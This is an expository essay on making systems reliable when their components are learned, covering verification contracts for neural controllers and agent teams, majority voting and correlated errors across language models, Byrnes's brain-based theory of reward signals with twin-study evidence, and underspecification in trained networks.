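A contract, like a supervisor's safety rule, can leave out a kind of harm. If a cleaning robot's contract says only that it must reach the next door, a run counts as a success under the theorem even if the robot knocks over a lamp on the way.

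Another problem arises if the controller and the components learn at the same time. Suppose the controller prefers a route because its model gives one component a success rate of 98%. If that component keeps learning and its success rate falls to 90%, the model is out of date, and the controller may keep choosing the wrong route. Changing the route also changes the states from which the components start, and therefore what they learn. Neary and colleagues limit this problem by training one component at a time and testing it before they recalculate the plan.

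### Proving a network's contract

For some components, a proof can replace the trial runs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, prove that a car steered by a neural network will stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road, with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading, *x*₀, and the one before it, *x*₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is

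if |*x*₀| ≤ 3.25 and |*x*₁| ≤ 3.25, then |output + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25

In other words, the output must be within 1.25 of *x*₁ − 2*x*₀. To see why this is enough, write the car's next position as its current position plus its velocity and the wind speed, and substitute the network's output into the velocity. The old position, velocity and wind speed all cancel, which leaves only these terms:

| What affects the next position | Largest effect |
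|---|---|
| Latest change in the wind | 1 |
| Network's deviation from *x*₁ − 2*x*₀ | 1.25 |
| Error in the latest reading, counted twice | 0.5 |
| Error in the reading before it | 0.25 |
| Total | 3 |

The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre. Its next reading can be at most 3.25, so the contract applies again at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

The proof has two parts. Specialised software checks that a particular network satisfies the contract, and a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) confirms that any function satisfying the contract keeps the car on the road. Engineers who retrain the network need to repeat only the first part.

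Earlier researchers joined two such halves by hand. Daggitt and colleagues wrote software that translates a single statement of the contract for both kinds of tool, so the two halves are less likely to rely on slightly different conditions. The team completed the car proof in four theorem provers and also proved the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. But the car's contract is a single inequality about two numbers, and nobody knows how to write a similar one for "this summary is accurate".

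### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can also prove what they can about a system and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines both kinds of evidence. In one example, an automatic braking system uses the middle of three distance readings, which come from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component. The radar's manufacturer guarantees a small error if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are close to the true distance, so the middle reading must be too, whatever the camera's reading.

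This argument covered 35% of the simulated situations, so all the testing time could go to the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues showed that the car keeps a safe distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of only 91.55%, which the combined method had beaten within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method gave 99.81% and whole-system testing gave 99.61%. This cuts the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

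To combine two components' results, the tool adds their success probabilities and subtracts 1, which again bounds the overall chance of failure by the sum of the components' failure probabilities. This bound holds even if the components' failures are related. But the two pieces of evidence must be independent, because the tool multiplies their confidence levels. In the braking example, two results with 99.9% confidence each gave 99.8% overall.

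The final percentage is only as accurate as its inputs. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified at least 99% of the time, and they used a simple model of the braking system's sensors. They also leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Writing the proofs has become easier, though. People took a long time to write those for the braking system, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes, and the tool checked them.

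### Contracts for a team

A contract specifies a result but not which agent should produce it. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, use such contracts to assign work among agents with different abilities. In their main example, agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each contract covers one event, such as pressing the blue plate.

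The program first chose a route on which the king had to press a yellow plate, but after almost a million training steps the king succeeded only 1% of the time. The program then switched to another route and reassigned several events, two of them to the knight. By the end, the estimated success rate for every event on the route was at least 98%.

Teams trained this way succeeded in every final test in three other environments, with five training runs in each. In a small timing trial, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Klukas and Neary state that their success estimates are not certified lower bounds, so the problem of estimating a worst case from samples remains.

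For teams, the method also assumes that while one agent works on an event, the others can wait without getting in its way. This holds for the chess pieces because two of them can occupy the same square, but a real robot waiting in a corridor may block another. The method handles only one event at a time, which makes the team slower in some environments.

### Contracts for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that language-model agents need contracts at three layers, because the information for each safety check becomes available at a different time. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks that its plan follows the instructions and the rules. Once the robot has observed the building, the second layer checks whether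 conditions allow the plan, and blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third layer controls the robot's movements, for example by limiting its force when it hands someone a glass of water.

If each of the three layers succeeds in 98% of runs, all three succeed in at least 94%, whether or not their failures are independent. If each 98% is instead the layer's success rate when the earlier layers have succeeded, the exact answer is the product, 94.1%. Another formula in the paper adds back too much by including the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers always fail together, in 2% of runs, the formula gives a safety probability of 100% when the true figure is 98%.

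Estimating the probabilities is much harder than combining them. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods for independent trials don't directly apply. The uncertainty also grows as layers are added. If a company replaces the language model, it can keep the same contracts, but engineers have to re-estimate all the probabilities from new runs. The paper presents this as a research agenda and has no experiment showing that such estimates can be made tight enough to use.

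### How far a coordinator contains its workers' errors

Most teams of language-model agents have no such contracts. A coordinator, usually also a language model, divides the task, gives the parts to worker agents and combines their results. The upper level is then learned too, and how well it limits the effects of the workers' errors has to be tested by experiment.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and similar amounts of computation. They report that independent workers amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and workers under a coordinator by 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how often tasks failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification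 measure also didn't help to predict performance once they had accounted for other features of the teams.

The success rates, averaged over eight or nine models, are more informative:

| Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Workers with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
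| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The coordinator did better than independent workers on five of the six tasks, but the independent teams were a weak comparison because their answers were joined together without checking. The coordinator clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, where workers could study news, company filings and business operations separately. A single agent crafted an item in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. The coordinated team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its computation on messages.

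The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per model, and all the models are more than a year old. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If that pattern holds, dividing the work will help on fewer tasks as models improve.

A coordinator may also notice a problem and fail to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, a coordinator keeps a record of progress and flags loops. This helped the system detect a problem in 41% of its failed runs, but it didn't respond effectively. In 90% of them, the system already had evidence that contradicted the error and didn't use it. Because the study covers only failed runs,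 it can't show how often a coordinator catches an error in time.

Measuring how errors spread is difficult. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents planned a trip after researchers planted errors, such as a wrong destination. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the automatic judge counted the report as a new error, so a team that was good at catching mistakes could appear to be spreading them.

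Measuring how each agent responds to faulty input can make these teams more predictable. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, combined such measurements into a model of the whole team and tested it on six kinds of workflow. Its predictions of how errors would affect the final answers had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the results directly. The model can help engineers find a team's weak points, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the team will fail.

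## Redundant components and voting

A hierarchy is only as reliable as the components it uses, and small failure rates add up over a long job. Engineers who can't improve a component can run several copies, or several different components, on the same input and take the answer most of them give. The voter is a very simple controller because all it needs to know about the task is how to tell whether two answers match.

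### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method was to feed the same input into three identical machines and accept the majority's output.

Suppose each machine is wrong with probability *η* and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

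3*η*²(1 − *η*) + *η*³ = 3*η*² − 2*η*³

With *η* = 5%, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Voting raises the error rate if each machine is wrong more than half the time, for example from 60% to 65%.

Voting also removes much of the effect of variation in a single part. If an update raises the error rate of one of three machines from 5% to 20%, the majority's error rate rises only from 0.7% to 2.2%, because that machine's output matters only when the other two disagree.

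If the voter itself gives the wrong output with probability *ε*, the total error is *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³), or 1.7% when *ε* is 1%. Such a system can't be more reliable than its last voter. If *ε* is one-sixth or more, repeated rounds of voting push the error towards 50%.

Von Neumann's construction roughly tripled the number of parts with each added layer of a calculation, which he considered impractical. His alternative carried each signal on a large bundle of wires and counted the signal as "on" when nearly all the wires were on. He shuffled the wires between stages because neighbouring wires from the same part would share its errors.

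### When errors have a common cause

Suppose an engineer knows that each of three machines is wrong 5% of the time, but not whether their errors are independent. The error rate of a majority vote could be anywhere from 0%, if no two machines ever fail together, to 7.5%, if errors always come in pairs. At 7.5%, the vote would be less reliable than a single machine. The rate can't be higher because the three machines' error rates add up to 15% and a wrong majority requires at least two errors.

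Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model of a shared cause. With probability *ρ*, all the components copy a single outcome, which is wrong with probability *η*. Otherwise they err independently. For three voters, the majority's error rate is

*ρη* + (1 − *ρ*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

With *η* = 5% and *ρ* = 50%, this is 2.5% + 0.4%, or about 2.9%. Adding voters shrinks only the second term:

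| Voters | Error if independent | Error if half of the behaviour is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2.5% |

Adding voters never brings the error rate in the last column below 2.5%. Making the components less alike would help more. With *ρ* = 10%, three voters have an error rate of 1.2%, which is lower than a thousand voters could achieve with *ρ* = 50%.

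### A million moves without an error

Voting can work extremely well when errors are nearly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

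It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was wrong roughly once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, a run would almost certainly have gone wrong within the first 5,000 moves. MAKER's procedure was:

1. It made a separate call to the model for each move, with the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position in the prompt.
2. The model answered with the next move and the position that would result.
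3. MAKER discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked again.
4. It collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. The winning position went into the next call.

To see why a lead of three is enough, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead. It contains *k* more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times that of the original. This is true of every such sequence, so

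chance that the wrong answer wins ÷ chance that the right answer wins = ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 99.9%, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 1,000 times rarer:

| Required lead | Wrong results per move | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Voting is practical only when each call handles a small piece of the task. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only 37% of the answers would be entirely right. With 10,000 moves per call, about one in 22,000 would be, and getting matching answers would take a very long time.

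The calculation also assumes that all moves are equally hard, which wasn't quite true. Before MAKER discarded any answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Many of the bad answers were long and confused, and the error rate rose to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Discarding long and malformed answers removed many of these double errors.

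One move still took 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved the same wrong disk. It wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the voter counted them as two different answers, and the correct answer eventually won.

### What the puzzle supplied

The puzzle has a known solution method, which Meyerson and colleagues put in every prompt. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Nobody had to work out how to divide the job, and each step depended only on the current position and the last move.

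Each step also has one right answer, short enough for a program to compare answers by exact match. Two good summaries of a document rarely match word for word, so a voter would need another component to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that component would make its own errors. The researchers could also calculate the right moves in advance, which let them measure the model's error rate on a sample and use it to choose the required lead.

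A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether a system can carry out a plan. They leave open how many important problems can be divided this finely. In a small follow-up, a version that split multiplication problems into parts on its own reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers, though these problems, like the puzzle, have short, exact answers.

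On other tasks, a model's most common answer is often wrong, and extra votes then make a wrong result more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of three answers is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested repeated sampling with 13 small open-weight models and up to 30 samples per question. On school arithmetic, a single answer was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time, but voting was barely more accurate than a single answer. The accuracies are low partly because most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. On rough numerical estimates, averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because about 87% of the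 squared error came from biases that a model repeated in every sample.

### Different authors, same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to use components built by different people. Software engineers have tried this since the late 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method, because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

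Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the classic test of the idea. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

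Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If their errors had been independent, the chance of this happening anywhere in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed 1% of the time, which is worse than any of them did. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult.

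The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its numbers don't apply to other software. A second version can still help detect errors. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, and Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. These systems use a fallback when the programs disagree, so they miss only the errors that both programs make in the same way.

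Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of this pattern may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models that both give the right answer would then count as making the same mistake.

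Shared mistakes also affect a model that grades other models' work. When a model judged others by its own answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. A system that replaces the vote with a learned judge can therefore still miss shared mistakes.

### When the vote loses to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

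The vote did beat the average model, which scored about 0.75. If 15 models of that accuracy had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so the weaker models alone don't explain the result. Voting is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but a company that has tested the models on its own questions may do better with the best one.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so Manrique and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that the group "knows" the answer even though a vote can't find it.

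### A ceiling on every vote

The co-failure rate is the share of cases in which every redundant component is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, calls it *β* and proves that

accuracy ≤ 1 − *β*

for any system that passes on one of its models' answers. This includes every vote, and every router, which is software that chooses a model for each question. The proof takes one line: when all the answers are wrong, whichever one the system picks is wrong.

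Chen measured how often all models fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or router could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. A program graded the answers, so models may have answered some of the 17 correctly in a form it didn't recognise. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router would have scored 11.2 points higher.

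Real routers gain much less than a perfect router would. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and the best one closed about 9% of that gap, which could be due to chance. Another router was a language model that read each question along with a description of every model's strengths. It always chose the model with the best overall score.

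Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and found that on harder questions, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member. Variety helped when the models in a group were about equally good, with three different models beating three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

The co-failure rate depends heavily on the format of the questions. At least one model was right on each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, there were 10 that no model got right. With options, at least one model in a large pool nearly always makes a lucky guess, which makes the ceiling look higher than it would be in most real work.

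The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, models that could revise their work after seeing others' answers improved from 34% to 62% on school arithmetic. Having one other model helped as much as having 29, so a second attempt at the problem probably accounts for much of the gain.

### What pairwise correlation leaves out

People who combine models often check how strongly the errors of each pair are correlated and take a low average as a sign that combining them will pay off. But for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine the co-failure rate. Consider two groups of three models, A, B and C, each answering four questions:

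| Question | Models that are wrong, first group | Models that are wrong, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, each of the three models is wrong on two of the four questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so the correlation between every pair is zero. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that all three models get wrong, is 0% in the first group and 25% in the second. Pairwise correlations don't show this difference because they don't record whether the third model was wrong on the same question.

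The example also shows that the ceiling doesn't predict how well a vote will do. A majority vote gets one question right in the first group, where the ceiling is 100%, and three in the second, where the ceiling is 75%.

Pairwise correlations can underestimate how often a large group of models fails together. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a version that used every pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The predictions were accurate for two models and got worse as the pool grew. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model gets wrong. If 5% of problems are of this kind and each model independently misses 20% of the rest, two models fail together on 8.8% of problems and ten on 5.0%, and adding more models makes almost no difference.

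Correlation can still give a limit. Anchan and Sen calculate that if repeated samples from one model are each wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12, the error left after any number of votes is at most 3.1%. That error could be zero, and the shared-cause model used earlier gives 0.7%.

To measure the co-failure rate, testers have to give every component the same questions and count how often all of them fail. This takes many questions when the rate is low. Chen found no shared failure among 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million graded cases without a shared failure. Replacing one model with a new version could mean repeating the test.

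## What a training signal fixes in a learner

A training signal changes the learned component itself, whereas voting and supervision leave it as it is. The learner acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If this works, the learner behaves well even when nobody is scoring it. How well it works depends on how much of the learner's behavior the score determines.

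### A simple teacher inside the brain

Genes shape an animal's behaviour without listing everything the animal will meet. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how they do this, which the magazine Asterisk describes. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth and builds its model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists largely of fixed, inherited rules. It sends out rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

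The steering subsystem rewards things that usually lead to survival and reproduction, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. Rewards for survival or reproduction itself would come too late to teach the animal anything. Squirrels and humans have similar learning subsystems, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because they find different things rewarding.

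The steering subsystem needs its own senses to give rewards at the right moment. One is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that can detect faces, movement and threats before the learning subsystem has learned to recognize faces.

Some findings in neuroscience fit this theory. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places the inherited rules. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond when a note moves closer to the tutor's song or further from it, and this correction switches off when the bird sings to a mate. These findings support the general idea of innate teaching signals more than Byrnes's version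 of it. Asterisk, though sympathetic, calls the theory far from validated in its details.

### Why adults might take after their genes

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes thinks that learning from rewards explains why adults' personalities depend a good deal on their genes and very little on how their parents raised them. This pattern seems to contradict the idea that people learn their goals and preferences from scratch through rewards, since parents hand out so many of a child's rewards.

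The first part of his argument is that learning never stops. Children learn whatever is most rewarding around their parents, then around their friends, and later in adult life. Their surroundings keep changing, but their inherited reward function, the rule that determines what feels good or bad, stays much the same. Over the years people try many ways of living and settle into those that suit their own reward function, while habits that were rewarding only at home fade.

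Parents are also weak trainers, even during childhood. Suppose a child enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. The brain can reward such a thought the moment it occurs, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Parents can praise obedience a few times a day, but they can't see the thoughts, and the child may not enjoy the praise. If praise came three times a day, each instance would need about 1,000 times the effect of a single internal reward to match the total effect of the internal rewards. The numbers are only illustrative, but the controller with the faster and better-aimed signal would usually have more influence on what the child learns.

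### What the twin studies show

Twin studies can test the pattern Byrnes is trying to explain. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Let *A* be the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes whose effects simply add up, and *C* the share that comes from growing up in the same home. Then

correlation between identical twins = *A* + *C*

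correlation between fraternal twins = *A*/2 + *C*

If the correlations are 0.5 and 0.25, *A* is 50% and *C* is zero. The remaining 50% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including luck and errors in the personality test.

Real results for personality look much like this. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (*Personality Genomics*, 2025) report that genes typically account for 30–60% of the variation and that the shared home typically has no effect. *Nuanced HEXACO*, which analysed individual questionnaire items in Croatia, Finland, Germany and the UK, found that the median effect of the shared home was zero in all four countries and that genes accounted for a median of 25–33% of the variation.

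The home matters more for some other traits and ages. *Missing compared to what?* cites a 2015 analysis of almost 18,000 traits of all kinds in 14.6 million twin pairs, which put the genetic share at 49% and the home's share at 17%. *Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy* (Austerberry, Mateen and colleagues, 2022) combined 139 studies of infant twins and found moderate to high effects of the home. This is what we would expect from Byrnes's argument if home effects fade once children leave, although researchers measure different traits in babies and adults.

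The twin formulas can hide a home effect when genes work in combination. Suppose that 20% of the variation comes from genes that add up, 20% from particular pairs of genes, and 10% from the home. Fraternal twins share only about a quarter of gene pairs, so their correlation is 10% + 5% + 10% = 25%, while identical twins' correlation is 50%. The formulas then give *A* = 50% and *C* = 0, although the home's true share is 10%. Byrnes acknowledges this problem in a later essay, *Heritability*, and relies on adoption studies, which don't have it. Those studies usually find that adults who grew up together are hardly more alike than their genes would make them.

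The genetic share is less certain. Joseph (2013), a critic of this research, cites an adoption study in which the personality scores of birth parents and the 240 children they had given up correlated at only 0.01 on average when the children were 16. He takes this as evidence against any genetic influence. The researchers who ran the study thought that genes were acting in combinations, which parents mostly don't pass on intact. Schwaba and colleagues report that common genetic variants, measured directly and added up, explain only about 10% of the variation in personality. They attribute the low figure partly to rare variants and combinations, which this method mostly misses.

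There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary differences between homes matter little for adult personality. Byrnes limits the claim to the usual range of middle-class homes, since few of the studies include extreme neglect or poverty. But the figures don't show that genes affect personality through rewards. One reader of his first essay pointed out that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and might learn to be anxious even with an average reward function.

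The figures also show that the same training signal, here an inherited reward function, produces noticeably different people. Identical twins start life with nearly the same steering subsystem, and most grow up in the same home, yet their personalities correlate at only about 0.5. Errors in the tests account for only some of the difference.

### Rewards that nobody finds

Another reader replied to Byrnes that a learner learns from the rewards it comes across, rather than surveying all possible rewards and choosing the best. Its early experience also influences where it goes next. A person might be able to reach a better way of living in principle, but need more than a lifetime to get there.

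In *Heritability*, Byrnes accepts this for some traits. Almost everyone tries being dishonest, vain or sociable at some point, so by adulthood people know how much they like each. But few people discover that they would enjoy living in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. People who grow up there are far more likely than other Americans to live there as adults because they know what the town is like, even though they get no special reward for living there.

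Suppose a person would love needlework but has only a 0.1% chance of trying it in any year. The chance of trying it within 60 years is about 6%. If a parent's hobby raises the yearly chance to 2%, the 60-year chance rises to about 70%. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the likely outcome is very different.

The home has a large effect on several traits of this kind. Studies find this effect for religious affiliation and political party, but not for how liberal or conservative people are. People get their regional accents from where they grow up, and the home matters about as much as genes for whether someone goes to college, a decision most people make while living with their parents. In a survey of Byrnes's online community, 72% of readers with exactly one sibling were the elder. He uses the same idea to explain this result, suggesting that younger siblings copy mainstream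 interests from an older one and never find the niche they would have liked. This explanation is a guess, and he acknowledges that such explanations are generally hard to confirm because people rarely know what would have happened otherwise.

A fixed reward function has its strongest effect on behaviours that every learner tries often, and a much weaker one on behaviours that a learner may never try. A learner can also deliberately avoid a reward, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to start craving it.

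### Rewarding a concept that doesn't exist yet

A steering system made of simple rules can easily reward sugar, because the tongue detects it. It is harder to see how such a system could make a scientist feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. The concepts "scientist" and "colleague" form during life in the learning subsystem and are not represented in the brainstem, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

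Byrnes proposes a set of learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one predicts a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or the urge to flee, using whatever is active in the learning subsystem at the time. It strengthens the connections that improve its predictions and weakens those that don't. If a dog bites a child in a park, both "dog" and "park" will at first predict fear. After several pleasant visits to the park without dogs, the prediction will come mainly from "dog". The steering subsystem can then respond to dogs through this prediction, though it has no concept of a dog.

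Laughter is one of his most developed examples. He thinks an innate circuit triggers it when an animal detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or a play fight. An assessor learns to predict this response in more and more abstract situations, until a person laughs at a joke. The innate rule is the same in everyone, but people learn to find different things funny.

Anyone who wants to give a learning machine a goal faces the same difficulty. A programmer can easily reward a robot for charging its battery, because a sensor measures the charge. To reward it for helping people to flourish, the programmer would need to know which pattern inside the trained robot stands for flourishing, and that pattern doesn't exist until the robot has learned it. Labelled examples could train something like a Thought Assessor. But if people are smiling in all the examples labelled as flourishing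 and in none of the others, "smiling" will predict the labels just as well as "flourishing", so the training signal can't separate the two.

Byrnes expects general AI to need a brain-like design with a learner that never stops learning. If it is developed from language models instead, the brain will be a less direct guide. The problem with the smiling faces doesn't depend on the design, however.

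### Equal scores, different learners

Suppose that every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and that no other animal does. A classifier gives a weight of *w* to the cow's shape and 1 − *w* to the grass, so its score for "cow" is

*w* × (cow shape present) + (1 − *w*) × (grass present)

Each term in brackets is 1 or 0. In training, the score is 1 for a cow and 0 for another animal, whatever *w* is, but for a cow on a beach the score is *w*. Training fixes the sum of the two weights, as the task in the finger experiment fixed the total force, but leaves *w* to chance.

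McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how large this effect can be in a real network. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

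The researchers then tested sentence pairs that used the same words in a different order. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Some copies had apparently learned to answer "yes" whenever the words matched, a shortcut that works for most ordinary sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that found that copies using this shortcut lay in a different "basin" from those using grammar. A basin is a region of similar networks with low training error. Moving gradually from one basin to the other means passing through networks that do worse.

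D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 image classifiers that scored alike until the photographs were pixelated. They call the general problem underspecification, which occurs when a training process can produce many models that do equally well on new data like the training data. They distinguish this from training data that favour the wrong answer. For example, some skin-cancer classifiers relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks helped to predict the labels, every copy of such a classifier would tend to learn the same fault. With underspecification, copies of the same model can learn different faults, much as neurons that fire alike can respond differently when they lose a channel. D'Amour's group found signs of underspecification in every area they tested, including medical imaging and the analysis of health records.

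If a good model and a bad one score equally well on the usual test, choosing the good one doesn't have to lower accuracy on that test. But to choose it, someone has to know which further test would tell the two apart.

### Does this still happen in newer models?

Newer and larger models show the same effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters six times on the same 460 hours of clear speech, changing only the random seed. On familiar recordings, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On recordings from a more varied public collection, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on these. Across three runs of an eight-billion-parameter version, the share differed by up to 0.06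 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 points on the more varied ones.

The differences didn't affect all speakers equally. Error rates were highest for Black speakers, and theirs varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. A company that tested only one version could easily misjudge how fair its training method was.

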